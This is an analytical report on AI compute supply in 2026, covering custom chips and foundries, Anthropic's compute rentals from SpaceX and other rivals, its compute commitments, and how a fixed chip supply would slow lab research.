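IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* argues that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have each closed the gap with Google in chips, power and models. For chips, this is convincing only for Amazon. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was already using Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at one Amazon campus in Indiana. OpenAI's Jalapeño began shipping only in mid-2026, and Meta plans to mass-deploy its most advanced chip, the MTIA 500, in late 2027.

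New chip designs also don't add to the world's supply of compute while TSMC has no spare capacity. If Meta gets 3-nanometer wafers for its own chip, someone else gets fewer. Meta may gain compute because it pays less per chip, but a small lab that rents Nvidia's chips gains nothing and may face higher prices.

### Attempts to find or build other factories

Google, Broadcom and Elon Musk are looking for more manufacturing capacity outside TSMC's Taiwanese factories, and TSMC is expanding in the United States, but most of this capacity doesn't exist yet.

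| Project | What the companies plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel for Google | More than 3 million TPUs for 2028 | Intel has tested the packaging, and the first TPU to use it is due in the second half of 2027 |
| Samsung for Broadcom | Multiyear supply, reportedly worth more than $200 billion | The companies signed a memorandum of understanding in July |
| TSMC in Arizona | Six chip factories and two packaging plants, as part of a $265 billion program | The first factory makes 4-nanometer chips |
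| Terafab (Musk) | A very large chip factory | No output |

Intel is Google's most concrete alternative to TSMC, but it may take over only the packaging. Herald Business' *Google to produce 3 million TPUs using Intel packaging* reports that Google decided on the contract after testing Intel's packaging for several months. TweakTown's *Google orders Intel Foundry to produce over three million TPUs for 2028* describes Intel as manufacturing the chips. Since the tests concerned packaging, TSMC will probably still make the processors. In that case, Intel would relieve the packaging bottleneck that reduced the 2026 forecast, but Google would still be exposed to a shortage of TSMC's wafers.

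Intel also has to make its packaging method, EMIB-T, reliable. EMIB-T connects processors and memory through small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon layer. Kuo reports in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* that 90% of units worked in development tests, compared with more than 98% for the established packaging method Intel uses as its benchmark. Kuo considers going from 90% to 98% harder than reaching 90%, and notes that results in mass production could be different.

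To get 3 million working TPUs, Google would need parts for about 3.06 million at a 98% success rate, or 3.33 million at 90%. At the lower rate, it would lose about 270,000 more sets of processors and memory, which are already scarce.

Even if everything works, 3 million TPUs would be only 20–25% of what Fubon expects Google to want in 2028. TweakTown gives a much smaller total of just over 6 million for 2027 and 2028 together, and Intel would handle about half of them. Intel would therefore reduce Google's dependence on TSMC more if TweakTown's forecast is closer.

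Samsung could in principle replace more of the supply chain, because it makes processors and HBM and can package them together. TrendForce presents Broadcom's agreement with Samsung as a way to diversify manufacturing. But a memorandum of understanding, like OpenAI's letter of intent with Samsung, usually leaves the binding terms for later. Much of the $200 billion could also be for memory, which would do little to replace TSMC. Google also couldn't send Samsung an existing TPU design unchanged, because engineers have to adapt and retest a design for each foundry's process.

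TSMC's Arizona site already produces chips, but its 4-nanometer process can't make the current TPUs or Trainium3, which need 3-nanometer production. The second factory should begin mass production in the second half of 2027. The site's packaging plants haven't opened yet, so most of its chips need packaging elsewhere. Even once the site is complete, TSMC will decide whose orders to fill, so it would protect American labs better against an earthquake in Taiwan than against losing their place in TSMC's queue.

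Musk's Terafab would go furthest, because an AI company's owner would also control the factory. Musk said in January 2026 that the choice was to "hit the chip wall or make a fab", and in March that the project would launch within a week. He has spoken of starting with 100,000 wafers a month. At the usual pace of construction, a factory begun in 2026 could open between 2028 and 2030. Tesla and SpaceX have never mass-produced advanced processors, so getting enough working chips from each wafer could take longer still. Terafab would also need lithography machines from ASML, and unless it makes its own memory, it would need to buy from the three companies that supply everyone else.

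### Which shocks Google could withstand

Google is well protected from trouble at Nvidia. If a design fault delayed Nvidia's next chip, or Nvidia sent more of its output to favored customers, Google could keep adding TPUs while most rivals waited. It would suffer mainly through cloud customers who want Nvidia's chips. Higher rental prices would help Google because it rents out compute. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay more for any extra capacity they needed.

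In a supply halt, Google could also give DeepMind more of the chips it already has. If it had moved a fifth of its 4 million running H100-equivalents to the lab at the end of 2025, DeepMind's compute would have risen by half, from about 1.6 million to 2.4 million. DeepMind would have gone from slightly behind OpenAI to having 1.4 times as much compute. Google could do this only once, and DeepMind would normally gain that much in about four months if its compute grew as fast as the world's has been growing.

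TPUs offer much less protection when the shortage is at TSMC, and could leave Google worse off than a company that buys from Nvidia. In a hypothetical example, Nvidia expects 60 of TSMC's 100 units of packaging, Google expects 15 and other customers expect 25. An accident reduces output to 80. If TSMC cut every order by a fifth, Google would get 12 units. If it filled Nvidia's order first and divided the rest in proportion, Google would get 7.5, half of what it expected. Google could buy more chips from Nvidia, as it already does for part of its compute, but it would have to pay Nvidia's margin and join its queue.

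## Anthropic's renting of chips from SpaceXAI and other rivals

Google can reassign chips to its lab when supply runs short, but Anthropic has almost no chips to reassign because it rents nearly all its compute. When demand for its models exceeded what its compute could serve in 2026, Anthropic rented more from competitors, including SpaceX, whose lab, SpaceXAI, trailed Anthropic in compute and model quality.

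### How Anthropic ran short

Anthropic's annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that a full year of growth at that pace would have multiplied revenue about 80 times, compared with 10 times in 2025.

Anthropic couldn't add compute as fast as demand grew. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Its capacity in spring 2026 therefore depended largely on forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic has since told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its compute and that it has underestimated its needs before.

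Because of the shortage, Anthropic limited how much people could use its models. According to the website devtake, Anthropic doubled the limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, once it could use SpaceX's chips.

In April Anthropic signed large new agreements with Amazon and Google, its main suppliers, and added CoreWeave. It had already signed with Microsoft in November 2025. The Amazon agreement commits Anthropic to spend up to $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, according to *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun* by saanyaojha. But Amazon aimed to have only about 1 gigawatt of its Trainium chips running for Anthropic under the expansion in 2026, and the rest would take years, while SpaceX already had a data center running.

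### The SpaceX agreements

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first data center in Memphis. It contained more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed the price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower rate at the start (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). By June the agreement also covered part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 chips.

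The companies expanded the arrangement several times between May and October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what each company had told the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
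| End of the term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Earliest date for notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under separate agreements |
| Notice period | 90 days, for either side | 90 days, for either side |

The first agreement alone greatly widened the compute gap between the two labs. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Moving 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have raised that to 4.7 times, without any new chips. But SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 at the time, so SpaceXAI didn't fall that far behind.

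### Why SpaceX rented to a stronger rival

SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic partly for technical reasons. Communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centers, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. This made the site less useful for training Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Anthropic could use the site without connecting it to other data centers, and it has spent years developing software that assigns each job to a suitable type of chip.

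Anthropic could also earn more from the chips. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers, so it earned almost seven dollars for each dollar of that spending. But most of its compute went to research, and it earned only about two dollars for each dollar it spent on all compute.

Suppose SpaceX could earn $3 an hour from a chip by running Grok, and Anthropic could earn $9 an hour from it by running Claude. Both companies would gain immediately from any rent between $3 and $9. But SpaceX might lose future customers to a stronger Anthropic. If it values that loss at $4 an hour, it should refuse any rent below $7. The loss is probably smaller for a lab that is already behind, because it has fewer customers to lose, so it may be more willing than a close competitor to rent out its chips.

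SpaceX also kept the option of taking the chips back. Elon Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). SpaceX could therefore collect rent while it enlarged Colossus 2 and put off a permanent choice between selling compute and competing in AI.

### Where scarce compute went

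When chip owners are willing to rent, scarce compute can go to the lab that earns the most from it. A lead in model quality can then produce a lead in compute, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. In a shortage, this would help leading labs, but those with the best-selling models would benefit more than those with the most hardware.

The process can also reverse. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models being weaker than competitors', especially OpenAI's Astra. If such a slowdown lasted, Anthropic would have less money to outbid others for compute, and a rival with better models would have more.

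In summer 2026, Microsoft gave up a preliminary agreement for an unbuilt 1.35-gigawatt campus in West Virginia, and Anthropic took its place in a $45 billion contract with the cloud company Nscale, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. In July, Anthropic was also reportedly discussing a $10 billion lease with Meta, another competitor (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026)).

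Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the first half of 2026, which fits this account. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. But price per chip didn't alone decide who got compute, because a startup that offered more per chip still couldn't fill a whole data center. SpaceX charged small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid roughly $10 to $12.

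In late November SpaceX cut its price for small customers to $10–$12 as well, according to a SemiAnalysis report described in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Small customers no longer paid a scarcity premium. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip. The price index company Ornn recorded price declines for several chips.

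| Nvidia chip | Recent peak | Price per hour, late November 2026 | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | November 11 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | November 8 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 (Blackwell) | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

SpaceX offered the returned H200s for delivery in early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price. In June it had told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity. It may still be able to find them easily, but apparently at a lower price.

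A few weeks of falling rents don't prove that the shortage is over. SpaceX expects to install many newer chips in 2027 and mostly rents out chips on short contracts, so it has a particular reason to find renters for its older ones early. Parekh adds that US limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free more compute for American labs.

Price levels also differ a lot between indexes. In mid-October, the average H100 rental price was $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, which can hardly explain a price more than twice as high. Changes within one index are therefore more informative than comparisons between indexes. At the June terms, Anthropic's payment was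 about $5.30 per chip-hour, averaged over old and new chips.

### Compute that the leading labs did not get

At the end of 2025, about half of the world's working AI compute, and probably more, was outside the five leading labs. This suggests that chips don't always go to the lab that could earn the most from them, although some other users may earn more from them than a lab would. Meta, for example, uses chips to run recommendation systems that support its advertising business, and it has no reason to rent out those chips unless a lab would pay more than they earn from ads.

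Contracts also slow how quickly compute can move. A cloud company can't give Anthropic chips that it has promised to another customer for three years. Large training runs need many chips close together, so a lab can't easily replace one big data center with small groups of chips that other users give up.

Within a large company, executives decide who gets the compute. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article by Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026), reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, an AI researcher. Less than two years later, Shazeer told a team that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. A compute shortage can therefore lead researchers to leave a lab even if its parent company owns more chips than any rival.

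Google's arrangement also shows how slowly compute moves to its best use. Google rents chips from SpaceX while using its own to serve outside customers. That can make sense if it has promised its chips to those customers, but in a market without contracts or switching costs, it would have little reason to do both.

### How startups and smaller labs fared

Clark and colleagues report that venture capital firms began offering access to AI chips to attract startups. San Francisco Compute inspects data centers and rents their capacity to customers from Nvidia to small AI startups such as Standard Intelligence. Its chief technology officer travels the world looking for unused compute, and in the spring was searching remote parts of the United States. So small labs could still get chips, but they depended more on investors and middlemen.

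Startups that rent compute from cloud companies and resell it also had trouble finding enough to rent. Some started buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* (November 2026). Buying protects them when a cloud company gives its capacity to a larger tenant, but it takes money that many startups don't have, and they would lose some of it if chip prices fell.

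Only weeks later, brokers told the same publication that some AI startups were trying to rent out servers they didn't need (The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). Both accounts can be true, because a startup that feared being shut out had good reason to sign for more compute than it needed, much as carmakers had ordered too many chips in 2021. Another startup might still not find spare servers in the place, quantity and month it needed.

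These startups had little effect on the gap between the leading labs, since few of them train models that compete with Claude or GPT. Their difficulty matters more for the gap between the leaders and everyone else. At the prices SpaceX charged before November, a small lab got roughly two-thirds to four-fifths as many Blackwell chips per dollar as a large one.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

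Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the SEC on October 26 before selling shares to the public, warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it computing power, need compute for their own AI products and could put those needs first. They could also learn how Anthropic's business works from its use of their data centers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. All three have invested in Anthropic and buy its models.

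Google has the most ways to influence Anthropic. It supplies Anthropic with TPUs and has agreed to support some of its data center financing. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic could therefore lose both revenue and Google's funding if customers left.

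The suppliers would also lose revenue if they cut Anthropic off. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, provided about $5 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, which would be about half of SpaceX's revenue if the rest of its business stayed the same size.

Anthropic has also promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $121.3 billion, $110 billion and $44.9 billion respectively, whether or not it uses the compute (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). But it pays only as they deliver the capacity. In a shortage, a supplier whose own lab needed the chips might delay delivery and accept a temporary loss of revenue.

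Anthropic uses many suppliers and types of chip, which Converge Digest argues means it no longer depends on any single bottleneck. But nearly all of those chips come from TSMC, and if one cloud company withheld capacity, the others might have none to spare.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $475 billion to more than $900 billion because they count different contracts on different dates.

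| Reported total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases of cloud computing from Anthropic's main partners |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts that begin in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimated $125–150 billion of TPU computing for 2028–2031 |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz and Downing | Probably all purchases and leases that Anthropic had signed by October |
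| $895.4 billion | Cape Fear Advisors | Commitments of every kind in the filing's first amendment, including conditional ones |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 amendment |

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the lowest figure, and also a total of up to $750 billion once chip leases are added. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives about $800 billion, as does Mowshowitz. Anthropic's filing supports a figure of that size. At the end of June, the company had $265.6 billion of minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, and it later added about $245 billion, for a total of about $832 billion. However, Global Data Center Hub warns that some of the filing's categories overlap.

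Forlini's total is lower even though it includes the TPU estimate for 2028–2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of commitments. Forlini also dates the $417 billion of contracts to December 31, 2025, but this must be a mistake because Anthropic's minimum purchases and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion on that date. They have since grown eightfold, almost entirely after demand exceeded Anthropic's compute.

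Each of these totals covers more than one year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and about half of the total by the end of 2030. The first year's bill slightly exceeds what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

Customers have promised Anthropic much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to customers that commit to several years of minimum spending, which would reduce the mismatch.

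Part of the compute may also never arrive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. For example, $34.9 billion of a contract with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't lease a suitable building. Anthropic warns that suppliers who can't borrow enough money may deliver late, deliver less or raise their prices.

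### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors, so it has a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in data centers that other companies build and operate for it. The first of these data centers opened in 2026. Anthropic still doesn't own much, and spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

Under the program, Anthropic commits to buildings and power early, because they take longest, and chooses most of the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. It can then install whichever type offers the most compute for the money. But in a shortage, it joins the queue for chips later than a rival that ordered its chips and building together.

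Lenders are providing about $35 billion for the chips in Anthropic's first TPU systems, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying. Five companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centers for these systems, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The developer Fluidstack will pay the rent on the data centers, and Google will provide support if Fluidstack can't (Epoch AI). Rijo reports that Broadcom can also accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent as debt at 9% interest. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so each dollar of postponed rent would grow to $1.54 after five years.

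Google and Broadcom therefore still have a large part in a program that Anthropic started in order to reduce its dependence on competitors. The main difference is that Anthropic controls the chips once they are running under its own lease, so it doesn't have to compete for them with a cloud company's other customers or the cloud company's own AI lab.

It is less clear how easily the program can keep growing. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because investors have been willing to lend against Anthropic's promises. But Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He sells compute to Anthropic and would benefit if its other sources of compute failed, but Anthropic also lists the loss of financing as a risk.

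The chip leases from Broadcom last five years, but some of the power contracts last 20, and some require Anthropic to pay fuel costs with no cap. If new chips stopped arriving, Anthropic could end up paying for buildings and power plants without the chips to put them to use.

### Whether owners would keep renting in a halt

Anthropic would have little protection if SpaceX wanted its chips back. SpaceX can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so Anthropic could lose the compute under the first by early April and under the second by the end of May. Almost all of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments falls due after September 2027. Even without a halt, Anthropic could lose the SpaceX compute before much of its replacement arrived.

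Losing these rented chips would severely reduce Anthropic's compute. Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. It doesn't name the supplier, but the amount almost matches what SpaceX received from its largest customer. Short-term compute costs more, so it provides a smaller share of the chips than of the bill. Even at twice the unit price of the rest, it would be about a third of Anthropic's compute.

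In the two-lab example, suppose A runs 60 units when deliveries stop, including 15 rented from B, and B runs 40. A leads in compute by 1.5 to 1, but the halt preserves that lead only while the lease lasts. If B takes its chips back, A has 45 units and B has 55, so B leads by 1.2 to 1.

SpaceX might prefer to raise the rent rather than end the agreements. Ending them would lose it about $37 billion a year at full delivery, and Grok would have to bring in a lot of revenue to replace that. The 90-day notice period would put SpaceX in a strong position to renegotiate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. If it spent the money on nothing else, it could pay the current SpaceX rent for three and a half years, or three times that rent for 14 months.

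In the earlier example, SpaceX refused any rent below $7 an hour. A halt would raise that minimum, because SpaceX could no longer buy new chips to replace the ones it rented out. It would also raise the most Anthropic was willing to pay, because Anthropic could not buy new chips either. SpaceX would be more likely to end the lease if it thought that a few hundred thousand more chips could let Grok catch up, or that AI would soon be worth far more than the rent.

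Chip owners without a leading lab would have less reason to stop renting to Anthropic. CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda need tenants to repay their debts, so they would probably keep renting but raise prices when contracts expired. Microsoft and Amazon have less to gain than Google from taking compute away from Anthropic, because their own models are further behind. Google would face the hardest choice, because its own leading lab could use the chips immediately, but taking them from Anthropic would damage Google's cloud business and its investment in Anthropic.

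Anthropic's multi-year contracts should at least protect the chips it is already using, because a supplier would have little excuse to take them back if new deliveries stopped. Returning 50,000 H200s made sense while rents were falling, but Anthropic would have wanted to keep them if deliveries had stopped.

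## What OpenAI and Anthropic could do with a fixed number of chips

If new chips stopped arriving, OpenAI and Anthropic could shift chips from serving customers to research and have AI agents do more of the research. How much progress this would preserve depends partly on how each lab divides its compute today.

### How the two labs divide their compute

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving customers in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs.

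Anthropic devotes more of its compute to research. Its filing lists a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and Downing reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving them, which is 27% of the bill. If all the rest went to R&D, research accounted for almost three-quarters of the bill.

The two labs may therefore have had about the same compute for research, even though OpenAI had 1.5 times as much in total at the end of 2025. Half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 73% of Anthropic's 1.19 million both come to about 0.87 million. The comparison is rough because it applies Anthropic's spending in 2026 to the chips it had in 2025 and assumes every dollar bought the same amount of compute.

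Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips used for this would add roughly 25% to either lab's compute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic controls those chips, so neither could move them to research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, so better figures on it may become available.

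### Moving chips from customers to research

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, split evenly between research and serving. If it moves a quarter of its serving compute to research, research gains 12.5 units and grows by 25%. The same step would give Anthropic much less, because it has fewer serving chips to move. The table also shows how long a lab would normally need to get the same increase if its compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

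| | OpenAI (50% serving) | Anthropic (27% serving) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra research compute from moving a quarter of serving | 25% | 9% |
| Normal time to gain as much | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Extra research compute from moving all serving | 100% | 37% |
| Normal time to gain as much | 6 months | Under 3 months |

Even if OpenAI stopped serving customers altogether, its one-time gain in research compute would only equal what half a year of growth used to add.

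OpenAI has shown that it can move chips quickly between research projects. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% over the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Chips that serve customers may be too scattered for large training runs, but they could run smaller experiments.

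The bigger obstacle to moving chips from serving to research is lost revenue. A quarter of Anthropic's serving compute cost about $600 million in the first half of 2026 and brought in about $4.1 billion. Leaving aside other costs, Anthropic would do better to keep its customers and use the revenue to rent research chips, unless rents rose about sevenfold. If the supply of new chips halted, rents might rise that far, or there might be no chips to rent.

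A lab that cut its service alone would lose customers to its rivals, perhaps for good, so each lab would want the others to cut back first. If every leading lab cut back at once, customers would have few alternatives and the labs could charge more. A lab that cut its service by a quarter and raised its prices by a third would earn the same revenue. OpenAI might find it easier to go first, because it serves around a billion users and could limit usage by those who don't pay.

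Anthropic would also need revenue to meet its existing contracts, although it would owe nothing for cloud capacity that its suppliers failed to deliver.

Better software could free some of the chips that serve customers without driving those customers away. If the compute needed to serve the same customers at the same quality fell by a factor of 3 in a year, a lab that split 100 units of compute evenly between serving and research could serve them with 17 units instead of 50, and research could grow from 50 units to 83. But customers have tended to use more AI as it improves, and a lab that offered them last year's quality would lose some of them to a rival with a better model.

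### Whether a lab with few users has more freedom

A lagging lab with few users can put nearly all its chips into research, so it may have more research compute than the leader. In the two-lab example, A has 60 units of compute when deliveries stop and B has 40. If A uses half its compute for customers and B uses a tenth, A has 30 units left for research and B has 36.

A could match B by moving a fifth of its serving compute, but it would lose roughly a fifth of its revenue. If both labs gave up all their customers, A would lead again by 60 to 40. B's advantage therefore lasts only as long as A wants to keep its business.

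B also has to pay for its chips without much revenue from customers. Meta can do this with its advertising revenue. SpaceX could have done so too, but instead rented hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic. Rents would rise in a halt, making it more tempting to rent chips out. A lagging lab therefore has more freedom only if its owner or investors are willing to forgo the rental income.

### How slower compute growth would delay progress

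Reassigning chips gives research a single boost. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what happens afterwards by modeling how AI progress depends on the growth of compute. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes in 50% of attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

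In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Ten times as much of this combined quantity makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Software efficiency improves through experiments, but new ideas may get harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes ever more experiment compute. With the values that the paper uses for OpenAI, the long-run rule is

growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experiment compute).

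If both kinds of compute quadruple every year, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. If both only double every year, the time horizon grows about 1.8-fold a year. This is half the growth rate, measured as the yearly change in the logarithm of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two open-weight model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share methods but differ in compute. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to weaken for the largest models.

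The paper then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The table shows how much this slowdown would delay several AI milestones, compared with compute growing at its past rate.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Week-long tasks, 50% reliability, if larger models gain less from compute | 7 years |
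| Month-long tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

A halt would be much more severe than this slowdown. The paper doesn't calculate the effect of a halt, but its equation for software progress allows a rough estimate. This estimate assumes that a fixed number of experiment chips adds the same absolute amount to software efficiency every year, and that efficiency was growing 3.5-fold a year when the halt began, as the paper estimates for recent years.

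| Years since the halt began | Software efficiency | Time horizon | Time horizon on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 35 |

In this calculation, leading labs need three years to make the progress that used to take seven months. Lagging labs slow down too. At a steady 2.5-fold improvement a year, SpaceXAI needed fourteen months to make up for OpenAI's compute lead. If the gains are instead constant in absolute terms, SpaceXAI needs about two years.

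The estimate is very uncertain. The paper's 95% range for past software progress is about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Leading labs could also soften the slowdown with larger training runs. The paper assumes that training takes only a tenth of R&D compute, so moving another tenth from experiments to training would double training compute and lengthen the time horizon by 37%, while reducing compute for experiments by only 11%. Like moving chips from customers, this would be a one-time gain.

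Later evidence from Epoch AI weakens the model's starting assumption that the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, including the time horizon, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If a new method can speed up progress that much, compute growth alone is a poor guide to what a lab could do with a fixed number of chips. But labs developed reasoning models while their compute was growing quickly, so it's hard to say whether they would have done so without that growth.

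The model also assumes that experiment compute, not labor, limits software progress. With human researchers added, halving compute growth still slows progress by 45%, compared with 50% without them. But the main model assumes that AI could not do enough research to keep progress accelerating on fixed chips. The newest evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is directly relevant to that assumption.

### How much of the research AI already does

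METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

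METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times its earlier pace, but other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. That could mean Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, but METR also suggests that its measurements may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

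METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that this leaves out the compute for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

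(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labor here includes work by AI. If labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI and 36% to R&D compute. AI's help alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, compared with about 1.7 times if AI accounted for the full 80%.

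Tadepalli's split assumes that extra compute doesn't become more expensive as a lab uses more of it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, notes that the full 80% could be attributed to AI only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that researchers are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

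This dispute matters if chip deliveries halt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. If that is true only because Anthropic can keep adding chips for experiments, it would no longer be true once deliveries stopped.

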